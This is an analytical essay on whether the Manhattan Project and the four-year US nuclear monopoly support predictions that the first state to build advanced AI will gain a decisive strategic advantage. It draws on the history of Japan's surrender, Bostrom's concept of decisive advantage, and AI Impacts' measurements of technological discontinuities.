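# The Manhattan Project analogy: when a new technology gives one state a temporary decisive military advantage

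## The Manhattan Project and the argument drawn from it

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, British scientists joined it, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No other country had such a weapon from July 1945 to August 1949, a period known as the nuclear monopoly. It is the standard example of a technology that suddenly put one state ahead of all others, and in recent years a number of people in government and industry have used it to predict what advanced artificial intelligence will do for whichever country builds it first. Whether the prediction follows depends on what produced the American lead and how much that lead was worth.

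### Fission and fissile material

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a far lighter element, among the products. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, then a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split roughly in half and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission. Fehner and Gosling (2012) explain in *The Manhattan Project* that a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission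 causes more than one further fission, the reaction grows exponentially. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between one split nucleus and a useful quantity of them at more than 20 orders of magnitude, which is at least 67 doublings. The chain reaction heats a reactor if it is controlled and explodes if it is not.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is fissile, but uranium-238 is not, because splitting it takes neutrons with more energy than most of those that fission releases. A critical mass of fissile material must be brought together fast enough that many nuclei split before the explosion blows the material apart.

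The hard part was getting fissile material. The two isotopes of uranium are chemically identical, so chemical processes can't separate them, and their masses differ by only about one percent. In 1940 nobody had a proven method of separating them in quantity. The project's engineers eventually built plants for three different methods. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily. In the electromagnetic method, a magnetic field deflects the lighter particles more than the heavier ones. In thermal diffusion, the lighter isotope collects near a heat source that runs down the middle of a tall column. Late in the war the engineers found that each method worked best at a different stage of enrichment, and they ran the three in series.

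Plutonium offered a way around isotope separation. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and decays by way of neptunium, and it does not occur in nature in any useful amount. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium in February 1941 and by May had shown that its isotope plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements. But a plutonium bomb was harder to design. A uranium bomb can work like a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another. In a gun design, plutonium would start its chain reaction too early and fizzle, so the designers had to surround it with explosives that compressed it evenly from all sides, a technique known as implosion. Ord estimates that the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs.

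### From discovery to monopoly

Physicists saw the military possibilities within weeks. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that Germany seemed to be working on it. Roosevelt set up a committee that October, but very little came of it. Ord counts three years of minor commitment, during which the government spent about $15 million in all, and describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. Its chairman filed away a British report that set out the theory of a workable bomb, and the American scientists learned of the British results only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why no one had replied.

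Serious work began in 1942. That September, Brigadier General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command, and the project received the highest priority for scarce materials. On 2 December, a group under Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago stadium. Groves put the isotope separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer headed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs.

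The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. About 13½ pounds of plutonium exploded with the force of some 21,000 tons of TNT. A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb struck Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered on 14 August. The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, four years and six weeks after Trinity.

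Other countries had started from the same physics. Ord counts five major powers in the war that attempted a bomb, and so treats the history as something of a natural experiment. Gosling (2010) describes the failures in *The Manhattan Project*. Britain lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival, and reluctantly accepted American leadership. The Japanese effort failed because of wartime shortages, and the Germans were little nearer to a weapon in 1945 than they had been at the start of the war. France, whose physicists had done important early work, fell under German occupation in June 1940. The German case is the most instructive, since German scientists did not understand the physics much less well than their rivals. Wellerstein (2013) argues in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that they lacked an industrial programme, and that this mattered much more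 than any gap in their physics.

### What it took

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time. Published totals differ mainly in their end dates. Ord gives $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, including $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent on modifying bombers and training crews. The site-by-site accounts in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* add up to $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, excluding the Air Forces' spending. Fehner and Gosling give $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but this figure seems to cover a longer period, because the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the same total for 1942 to 1946.

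Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP), and the whole programme cost roughly 0.75 percent of one year's GDP. The Congressional Research Service also puts the peak at 0.4 percent of GDP, or 1 percent of federal spending. This was a lot to spend on a single weapon that might not have worked, but Ord estimates that the war cost the United States as much as the whole programme every nine days.

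Wellerstein calculates that about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the plants that made fissile material, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, which dominates popular accounts of the project. Nearly three quarters of all spending was on building and equipping sites rather than running them. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and he cites Oppenheimer, who told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have built it.

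The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand, according to a once-secret personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). At most a couple of thousand of them were at Los Alamos. The total number of people who took part was higher than the peak because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at an average of 20 percent a month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, but he had to assume an average turnover rate, so the figure is best treated as roughly half a million.

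### The argument in five premises

People who use this history to make predictions rarely set out their reasoning in full. They argue that the first state to build a certain technology will gain, at least for a time, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including by preventing them from catching up. This argument depends on five premises.

1. The technology has a threshold. Effort below a certain level yields almost nothing, and effort above it yields a great deal. A country with half a critical mass of uranium-235 does not have half a bomb.
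2. Crossing the threshold brings a large jump in capability, equal to many years of ordinary progress.
3. The holder can turn the jump into military dominance soon enough. This takes weapons in sufficient numbers and the means to deliver them, as well as a working prototype.
4. Rivals need years to match the technology or to find a counter to it.
5. The holder is able and willing to use the interval.

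Each premise can fail while the others hold. If capability grows in proportion to effort, a rival with half the leader's budget has roughly half the leader's capability, whereas a threshold would have left it with none. Crossing a threshold may also bring little gain, since a state can spend for years on a device that turns out only slightly better than the one it replaces. Even an enormously powerful weapon will not let a state dominate others if its factories can make only three a year, and a large arsenal is worth less if the enemy can copy the weapon within months or hide from it. A government with all these advantages may still decline to threaten or fight, or may want things the weapon cannot compel.

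An argument with this many premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion only about 33%. The premises are probably related, though, since a threshold that is expensive to cross also slows the rivals who have to cross it later.

If a premise fails, the technology may still be very important. It brings a large improvement that rivals come to share or learn to live with, but it does not give one state a brief period in which it can dictate to the rest. The next sections test the premises first on the bomb, then on other weapons and AI.

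### Who makes the comparison for AI, and who rejects it

A call for a "new Manhattan Project" can mean that the government should organise an effort on that scale, or that the winner will gain a military advantage like the one the United States gained in 1945. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, means both. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level. He writes that AGI will belong to a category "more like nukes than the internet". He expects superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task, to follow shortly, and he thinks a lead of months in it could decide a war.

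Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, uses the comparison to give urgency to a national effort. At Oak Ridge in February 2025 he announced the start of "Manhattan Project 2" and said that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first, as the Nashville radio station WPLN reported in *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. His immediate purpose was to promote nuclear energy as a source of power for AI. The White House has since made the same comparison in the executive order for its Genesis Mission, a plan to link the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts, have a more directly military aim. In a February 2025 essay they call for a new Manhattan Project to build AI weapons, which they expect to be the deterrent of this century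 as the bomb was of the last, and complain that AI made up only 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's 2024 budget request. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen recount that a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a project on the Manhattan model in November 2024. Kwon and Jensen want the Army to help build and guard the data centres.

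Most of the critics object to the project as a model of how to organise research. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (Burnham and Fixler, 2025) says the comparison rests on "a misunderstanding", because the bomb grew out of decades of open science and steady public funding, with three years of crash effort at the end. In a *Financial Times* column that the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* ran in Arabic as "AI is not the new Manhattan Project", the historian Adam Tooze points out that the original was state industrial policy, whereas the leading figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a column in Mint, likewise calls the two efforts polar opposites, since the government began and oversaw the first while the second was private from the start. *Genesis* (Dans, 2026) finds the comparison too narrow for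 the Genesis Mission, because the wartime project produced one particular technology and the mission is supposed to produce discoveries in general.

Ord studied the bomb to see what it might teach about technologies such as AI, but he is cautious about drawing lessons from it. He notes that the new technologies are not weapons, that companies may do much of the work that national programmes did in the 1940s, and that even under identical conditions events might have turned out differently a second time. He recommends reading the history for hints about dangers and strategies rather than as a map, much as one would read a traveller's account of a neighbouring country.

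## What makes an advantage decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's reading guide to his chapter on the subject, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom distinguishes this from a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a singleton, but it could also use it in other ways.

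The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is very high. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack. Some recent writers set the bar lower. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses the term for unrivalled dominance in which competitors are "greatly militarily outmatched". But a state can outmatch an opponent and still fail to control it, as the United States did when North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being far weaker for decades.

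The advantage also has to belong to someone who can act on it. Grace points out that AI systems could together become far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because many different owners might control them. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

### Four weaker kinds of advantage

Being the only state with a weapon does not necessarily make that state stronger, let alone give it a decisive advantage. During the Second World War, only the United States developed a bomb that released live bats carrying small incendiaries, and it never used the bomb in combat.

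Superiority in numbers or quality is a greater advantage, but it does not guarantee victory in battle. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour, yet France fell in six weeks.

An army can also win its battles without gaining much leverage over the enemy government. American forces won most of their large engagements in Vietnam, yet the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 did not make its leaders concede. *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) lists this campaign and the Soviet operations in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1988 among attempts at coercion that failed even though the attacker had superior forces and did great damage. Pape argues that coercion is harder than deterrence because the target usually cares more than the attacker about what is at stake and so will accept greater losses, particularly when the attacker demands part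 of its homeland.

Bargaining leverage comes closest to a decisive advantage, but it may work on some opponents and not others. Pape notes that Nazi Germany compelled Austria and Czechoslovakia to submit to its rule. Germany tried to coerce Britain in 1940 and failed. A decisive strategic advantage would have also worked on Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and would have kept all of them from recovering.

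### The opponent and the aim

Whether a weapon is decisive depends on its owner's opponents and goals. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Today the owner would probably have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation, which *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls "a high bar."

Rivals have an easier task than the leader because they only need to stop the leader from dominating them. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that a state or AI system can usually acquire the power to resist domination before a competitor can acquire the power to dominate.

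Whether a weapon is decisive depends heavily on the opponent. When the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, only remnants of the Japanese navy survived, Allied air forces far outnumbered Japan's, and American ships and submarines had cut off most of its imports. The bombs killed about 220,000 people, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat*. The Soviet Union had just won a war with Germany in which it lost some 27 million people. It had kept fighting after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. There is little reason to think that damage to two cities would have made its government give in, though what a larger arsenal could have done is a separate question.

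Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the state's aim. By the summer of 1945, the United States had largely ended Japan's ability to attack it. But it wanted unconditional surrender, so that it could occupy Japan and change its political system. This required a Japanese government willing to surrender and armed forces willing to obey. Frank shows in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were sure of neither. In the worst case, American forces would have had to defeat four to five million Japanese servicemen group by group.

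### Japan in August 1945

Historians still disagree about what moved Emperor Hirohito and his ministers to surrender. The atomic bombs appear decisive because Japan surrendered so soon after them, but the Soviet Union also entered the Pacific war that week. It had been neutral until it declared war on 8 August, and it invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early the next morning, between the two bombings. On 10 August Hirohito decided to accept the Allied terms in the Potsdam Proclamation on condition that the imperial house survived. He dropped the condition on 14 August.

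The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank attribute Japan's surrender mainly to the bombing of Hiroshima. Frank describes *Ketsu Go*, a strategy that Japan's leadership approved in June 1945. The army planned to inflict such heavy casualties on an American invasion that the United States would offer better terms. If the Americans could destroy Japan from the air with a few aircraft, they had no need to invade, and the plan was useless. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki gave almost exactly this explanation in December 1945. Asada and Frank also rely on Hirohito's remark to his foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, on 8 August that the new weapon made it "less and less possible to continue the war". When Hirohito announced the surrender to the public, he mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet entry into the war.

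One reason for doubt is that Japan had already endured destruction on this scale. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, 279 B-29 bombers dropped about 1,665 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo. The fires burned out nearly 16 square miles of the city and killed at least 80,000 people, perhaps 100,000 or more. At Hiroshima, a single B-29 dropped one bomb weighing less than five tons, and about 140,000 people died. The atomic bomb required far fewer aircraft and bombs, but it did not kill many times more people than the Tokyo raid. Japan fought on for five months after that raid, while American bombers burned dozens of other cities.

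Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that civilian deaths were not a major consideration for Japan's leaders, and that Soviet entry into the war did more than the atomic bombs to make them surrender. Before the invasion, they hoped Moscow would mediate a peace. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Foreign Minister Togo sent an urgent telegram telling his ambassador in Moscow to get the Soviet answer. The Soviet attack ended this hope. Ward Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, similarly argues that Japan's plans for diplomacy and for a costly battle both remained possible after Hiroshima, but not after the Soviet invasion.

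Testimony from several Japanese commanders supports this. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, later said that Soviet entry "did more to hasten the surrender" than the bombs. On 13 August Suzuki warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. When Hirohito ordered his soldiers and sailors to lay down their arms on 17 August, he cited the Soviet attack but did not mention the bomb.

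Frank replies that the army had already written off Manchuria, so its loss did not affect the plan to defend the home islands. He also distrusts testimony that officers gave years afterwards. Hasegawa's answer to the first point is convincing, since the invasion could end the hope of mediation whatever happened on the battlefield. His argument about the timing of the Supreme War Council's meeting is weaker. He stresses that the council, the inner group that directed the war, did not meet until after the Soviet attack. But by his own account, Suzuki's cabinet secretary was already arranging a meeting for the morning of 9 August before news of the attack arrived. Hasegawa replies that the meeting needed a new summons and was called with an urgency that had been missing after Hiroshima. This is a fair point about mood, but the council would probably have met that day anyway.

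Pape argues more generally that conventional coercion works by exploiting an opponent's military weaknesses until the opponent can no longer achieve its aims by fighting, and that hurting civilians does little. In his view, neither the atomic bombs nor the firebombing was decisive in Japan. Blockade and defeat had left the country unable to defend itself, and the Soviet attack made this plain to its leaders, so his explanation overlaps with Hasegawa's. Frank gives good evidence of how desperate Japan's position was. He reports that staff papers for the June conference predicted a collapse in the food supply, and that the vice army minister told parliament that food shortages would end the war within a year.

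Still, the same conference resolved to fight on. In July the ambassador in Moscow advised Togo that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, and Togo rejected even that. Meanwhile the army massed fourteen divisions on Kyushu, the southern island where it correctly expected the Americans to land. American planners had counted on outnumbering the defenders by three to one, but on 29 July General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the ratio was heading towards one to one. Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes that "true defeat and surrender are two different things." The blockade does much less to explain why Japan gave up in the second week of August than why it could not win.

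The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered before November 1945 even without the atomic bombs or Soviet entry into the war. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa agrees with Barton Bernstein, another historian, that the survey's own evidence does not support this conclusion.

Hasegawa's argument about timing seems stronger, but the atomic bombings and Soviet entry into the war came too close together for anyone to be sure. The army's deputy chief of staff, Torashiro Kawabe, described Soviet entry as the greater shock but declined to say which had mattered more. Hasegawa calls neither a knock-out blow. He thinks Soviet entry alone would almost certainly have ended the war before November, and that two bombs alone probably would not have. Yet the United States expected to have seven bombs by then, and he says he cannot tell how Japan would have responded to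 all of them. SAASS Wiki's reading notes, *Robert Pape, Bombing to Win (1996)*, attribute Japan's defeat to bombing, blockade and the Soviet attack together, which is probably safer than crediting any one of them.

Even if Asada and Frank are right, the bombs worked by removing the last strategy of a country that had already lost its navy, its trade and its allies. Japan's surrender is therefore weak evidence that the bombs could have coerced a state with an undefeated army.

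### An advantage the holder would not use

If the United States could have dominated the Soviet Union but was never going to try, it is not obvious whether it had a decisive strategic advantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, suggests that the American lead probably was decisive and that the United States "didn't push it". This fits Bostrom's approach, which treats gaining the advantage and using it as separate questions. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on his chapter, lists reasons why human powers hold back even when they might win: they fear losing what they have, their own members may turn against the plan, and the plan may be too expensive or morally unacceptable.

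One of Christiano's readers thought the United States held back because killing millions of people outside self-defence would have been politically unacceptable, and concluded that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's values. Another argued that American leaders did not know their monopoly would last four years, since some planners expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty, and that an advantage is decisive only if its holder can recognise it. A third denied that the United States could have won with the few bombs and slow bombers it had. Someone replied that the arsenal was small because the government had chosen not to exploit its lead, and that wartime production would have made it much larger.

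The objection about values seems to combine two different obstacles. A president who could order an attack but decides against it has the capability but not the will. If the public, Congress or the armed forces would stop the attack, the government may lack the capability, however many bombs it owns. Bostrom's definition covers "other advantages" as well as technology, and it seems reasonable to count political control among them.

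It is still useful to keep the word "decisive" for what the holder could do if it tried. If the word also depended on willingness to act, nobody could say that a state had passed up a decisive advantage, and a change of leader could create one without any new weapons. But restraint hurts the holder if rivals can see it. Rivals who are confident that the holder will never attack have no reason to make concessions to it, and they can spend the time building the same weapon.

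## Thresholds and the size of the jump

The argument's first two premises are that the weapon had a threshold and that crossing it brought a large jump. Most of the work on the size of the jump comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its researchers studied the atomic bomb, among other cases, to find out how often technologies improve abruptly.

### Measuring a jump in years

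AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts collects the record values of some measure over time, decides whether the trend so far looks linear or exponential, and takes its average rate. It then calculates how long the old trend would have taken to reach the new record from the last one, and subtracts the years that passed between them. In its example, a trend has been rising by two units a year, the last record was 600 units five years ago, and a new invention reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

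AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls one robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departed from it. That judgment is subjective, but the test is needed because a departure from the trend line means little if the earlier records were widely scattered around it.

The usual measure of an explosive's strength is its relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so its factor was roughly 4,500. The best earlier explosive in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* is hexanitrobenzene, with a factor of about 1.8. The data start around the year 800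 with gunpowder, at about 0.5, so the factor doubled less than twice in over 1,100 years, or about once every 620 years. At that rate, the increase from 1.8 to 4,500, a little more than 11 doublings, would have taken about 7,000 years, which is also the figure AI Impacts reports. Discover magazine printed an earlier AI Impacts estimate of about 6,000 years.

The number is imprecise because the data come from an online timeline and a Wikipedia table, which leave out many improvements between 800 and 1942. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years if it drops gunpowder from the exponential trend, or if it assumes a linear one. A straight line through the two end points above would give about four million years, because explosives had been gaining only about a thousandth of a unit a year. The exact figure therefore means little, but the jump is large on any reasonable reading of the data.

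If anything, the comparison understates Fat Man's advantage, since Fat Man's weight includes its casing and the other figures cover only the explosive. The British Grand Slam, the heaviest conventional bomb of the war, weighed 9.9 tonnes and had the force of about 6.5 tonnes of TNT. Its factor as a complete bomb was therefore about 0.66, and Fat Man's was about 6,800 times higher.

The improvement continued after 1945. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) puts the best factor of 1960 at 5 million, ten more doublings in fifteen years. AI Impacts did not check whether any of the later steps was also a discontinuity.

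### The chain reaction

People often explain the jump by the chain reaction, which does have a sharp threshold. Physicists describe the reaction with the multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a reaction starts with *N* fissions, *N* × *k*ⁿ fissions take place *n* generations later. The table shows the number of fissions in each generation, starting with 1,000.

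| Generation | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 117,000 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 13.8 million |

With *k* at 0.9, the reaction dies out after about 10,000 fissions, far too few to notice, but at 1.1 it grows until the material runs out or flies apart. Reactor operators hold *k* at 1.

Neutrons escape through the lump's surface, and a larger lump loses a smaller share of them because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the amount of material at which *k* reaches 1. Adding material to a lump just below that mass has almost no effect until the last small addition, which has a very large effect.

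Other explosives also have this kind of threshold. *Don't fear the strangelet*, an essay on the website LessWrong about hypothetical bombs that use exotic physics, gives two conditions for any runaway reaction: it must release energy, and each step must produce more of whatever sustains the reaction than it uses up. Grace points out that older explosives depended on chain reactions as well. A charge of TNT also either detonates or does not, but people don't generally think of TNT as thousands of years ahead of gunpowder.

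Grace also argues from dates that the threshold explains only a tiny part of the discontinuity. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium was important until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if there had been no threshold and bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress, at the historical rate, each year.

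People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have the chain reaction in mind. Grace cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In the analogy, adding intelligence to a system does little until the system can improve itself, after which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a hypothesized rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. This analogy concerns *k* passing 1, not the 7,000-year jump. Grace worries that readers will remember only that AI resembles nuclear weapons and that nuclear weapons were a staggering leap, and will wrongly infer that AI is likely to be one too.

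### The gap between chemical and nuclear energy

AI Impacts attributes the jump to the change from chemical to nuclear energy. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons that the electromagnetic force holds around atoms, while fission rearranges the nucleus, which is held together by the much stronger nuclear force. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy in a kilogram of various materials. Gunpowder holds 3 megajoules and TNT 4.6. Nothing on the list falls between compressed hydrogen, the highest chemical entry at 142 megajoules, and the radioactive decay of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which is the lowest nuclear entry at about 584,000. The fission of uranium gives about 80 million.

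Chemists could not have closed this gap by working harder. The explosive octanitrocubane, which they first made more than half a century after the war, is only about 2.4 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was more than 3,000 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT, even though little more than 1 percent of its uranium underwent fission.

But a better source of energy doesn't always bring an immediate jump in performance. Grace gives the example of cars with jet engines. The first ones to beat the land speed record were not much faster than the piston-engined cars before them, but they improved much more quickly afterwards. In AI Impacts' data, the record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet cars arrived and by 164 a year afterwards. Nuclear weapons might have started the same way, with a bomb barely better than TNT.

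In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano explains the jump by combining the energy gap with the chain reaction. There are only a few kinds of potential energy, and a given mass can hold far more nuclear energy than chemical energy. A new technology can usually start in a cheap form that is weak or unreliable, which fills the gap between the old technology and the mature version of the new one. Christiano argues that the chain reaction ruled this out. A nuclear weapon could be worse by being more expensive, but accepting a weaker or less reliable one would not make it much cheaper. He therefore thinks that the usual expectation of gradual progress does not support a strong prediction about the bomb, and he calls the case for a discontinuity here "much stronger than any other technology."

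Christiano adds that the gap mattered because war is sensitive to energy density. Nuclear power uses the same physics but does not seem to have been a major discontinuity. One likely reason is that a power station stays in one place, so the weight of its fuel matters much less than the cost of its electricity.

Grace's February 2015 essay reaches the same view by imagining a different history. If people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and had put a little effort into weapons each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones. This is a little hard to square with her January writing, which gave the threshold almost no credit. Probably the best way to reconcile the two is to say that the energy gap determined how powerful the first bomb would be, while the threshold ruled out weaker bombs that might have come before it. The absence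 of weaker bombs would have mattered a great deal in a slow programme, but progress in one that took less than seven years would have looked abrupt with or without them.

The claim that weak bombs were impossible is too strong. A commenter on Grace's essay objected that very weak nuclear weapons can be built, and the United States later fielded one, the Davy Crockett, with a force of about 20 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that Grace had meant explosive power for a given weight. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed 23 kilograms, so it was still several hundred times better than TNT on that measure. The second commenter added that a weak bomb matters only if it would have been easier to make, since a small weapon that costs as much as a large one might as well not exist. Christiano's version of the argument survives the objection because most of the Manhattan Project's money went on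 plants for fissile material, which a government would have had to build even for a weak bomb.

The cost of the plants suggests that production also helps explain the suddenness of the jump. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor argues against crediting the jump entirely to the physics of a supercritical mass, because scaling up uranium and plutonium production was part of the technological progress. Another disagreed, and accused people who play down the discontinuity of choosing the period and the measure to fit a story. Production does seem to explain why the bomb appeared in 1945 and not in 1941. The plants accumulated material gradually, and this progress didn't appear in any record of explosives until there was enough material for a test. But production does not explain why the first test was thousands of times better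 than TNT.

### How unusual the bomb was

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) reports at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends it covers (32 percent), caused by ten events in total.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
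| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
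| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The bomb's figure is more than three times the next highest in the table. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis after penicillin, in the strength of chess programs, or in the energy of particle accelerators.

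These results overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They describe their rate as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on LessWrong, finds big discontinuities in 12 of the 50 technologies on a different list. If a closer look confirmed that a third of these were large and robust, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent. A response suggests that even 8 percent may be too high, given how many rounds of selection AI Impacts' cases had gone through.

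*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists four features of nuclear weapons that might help explain their jump: a new physical phenomenon, massive investment, a threshold in the mechanism, and people understanding the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. The superconductor YBCO also involved a surprise in basic science. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 degrees above absolute zero, but YBCO superconducts at over 90. Grace is unsure what to make of this, because by her rough count the twentieth century had about 70 comparable changes in basic science, so one or two could easily be on the list of discontinuities by chance.

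Two of the other events involve a different kind of threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew farther after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 two British airmen made the crossing in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the best liner, and sixteen years of gradual gains in speed appeared in the record at once. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, so if it had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

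With missiles, the speed of delivery had to jump in the same way. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, so any missile that could cross had to be far faster than the aircraft of 1957. The shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by following the strength of explosives, but Grace notes that an observer who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this drop in delivery time.

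### Whether the jump depends on the measure

Almost any invention can look abrupt on the right measure. The telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Its 400-year discontinuity is also doubtful, because warships had been growing faster and faster, and if AI Impacts fits a steeper curve to them, the discontinuity shrinks to between 11 and 13 years. The Eiffel Tower represents about 10,000 years of progress in the height of structures, more than the bomb does in explosives, though AI Impacts does not count the tower's discontinuity as robust.

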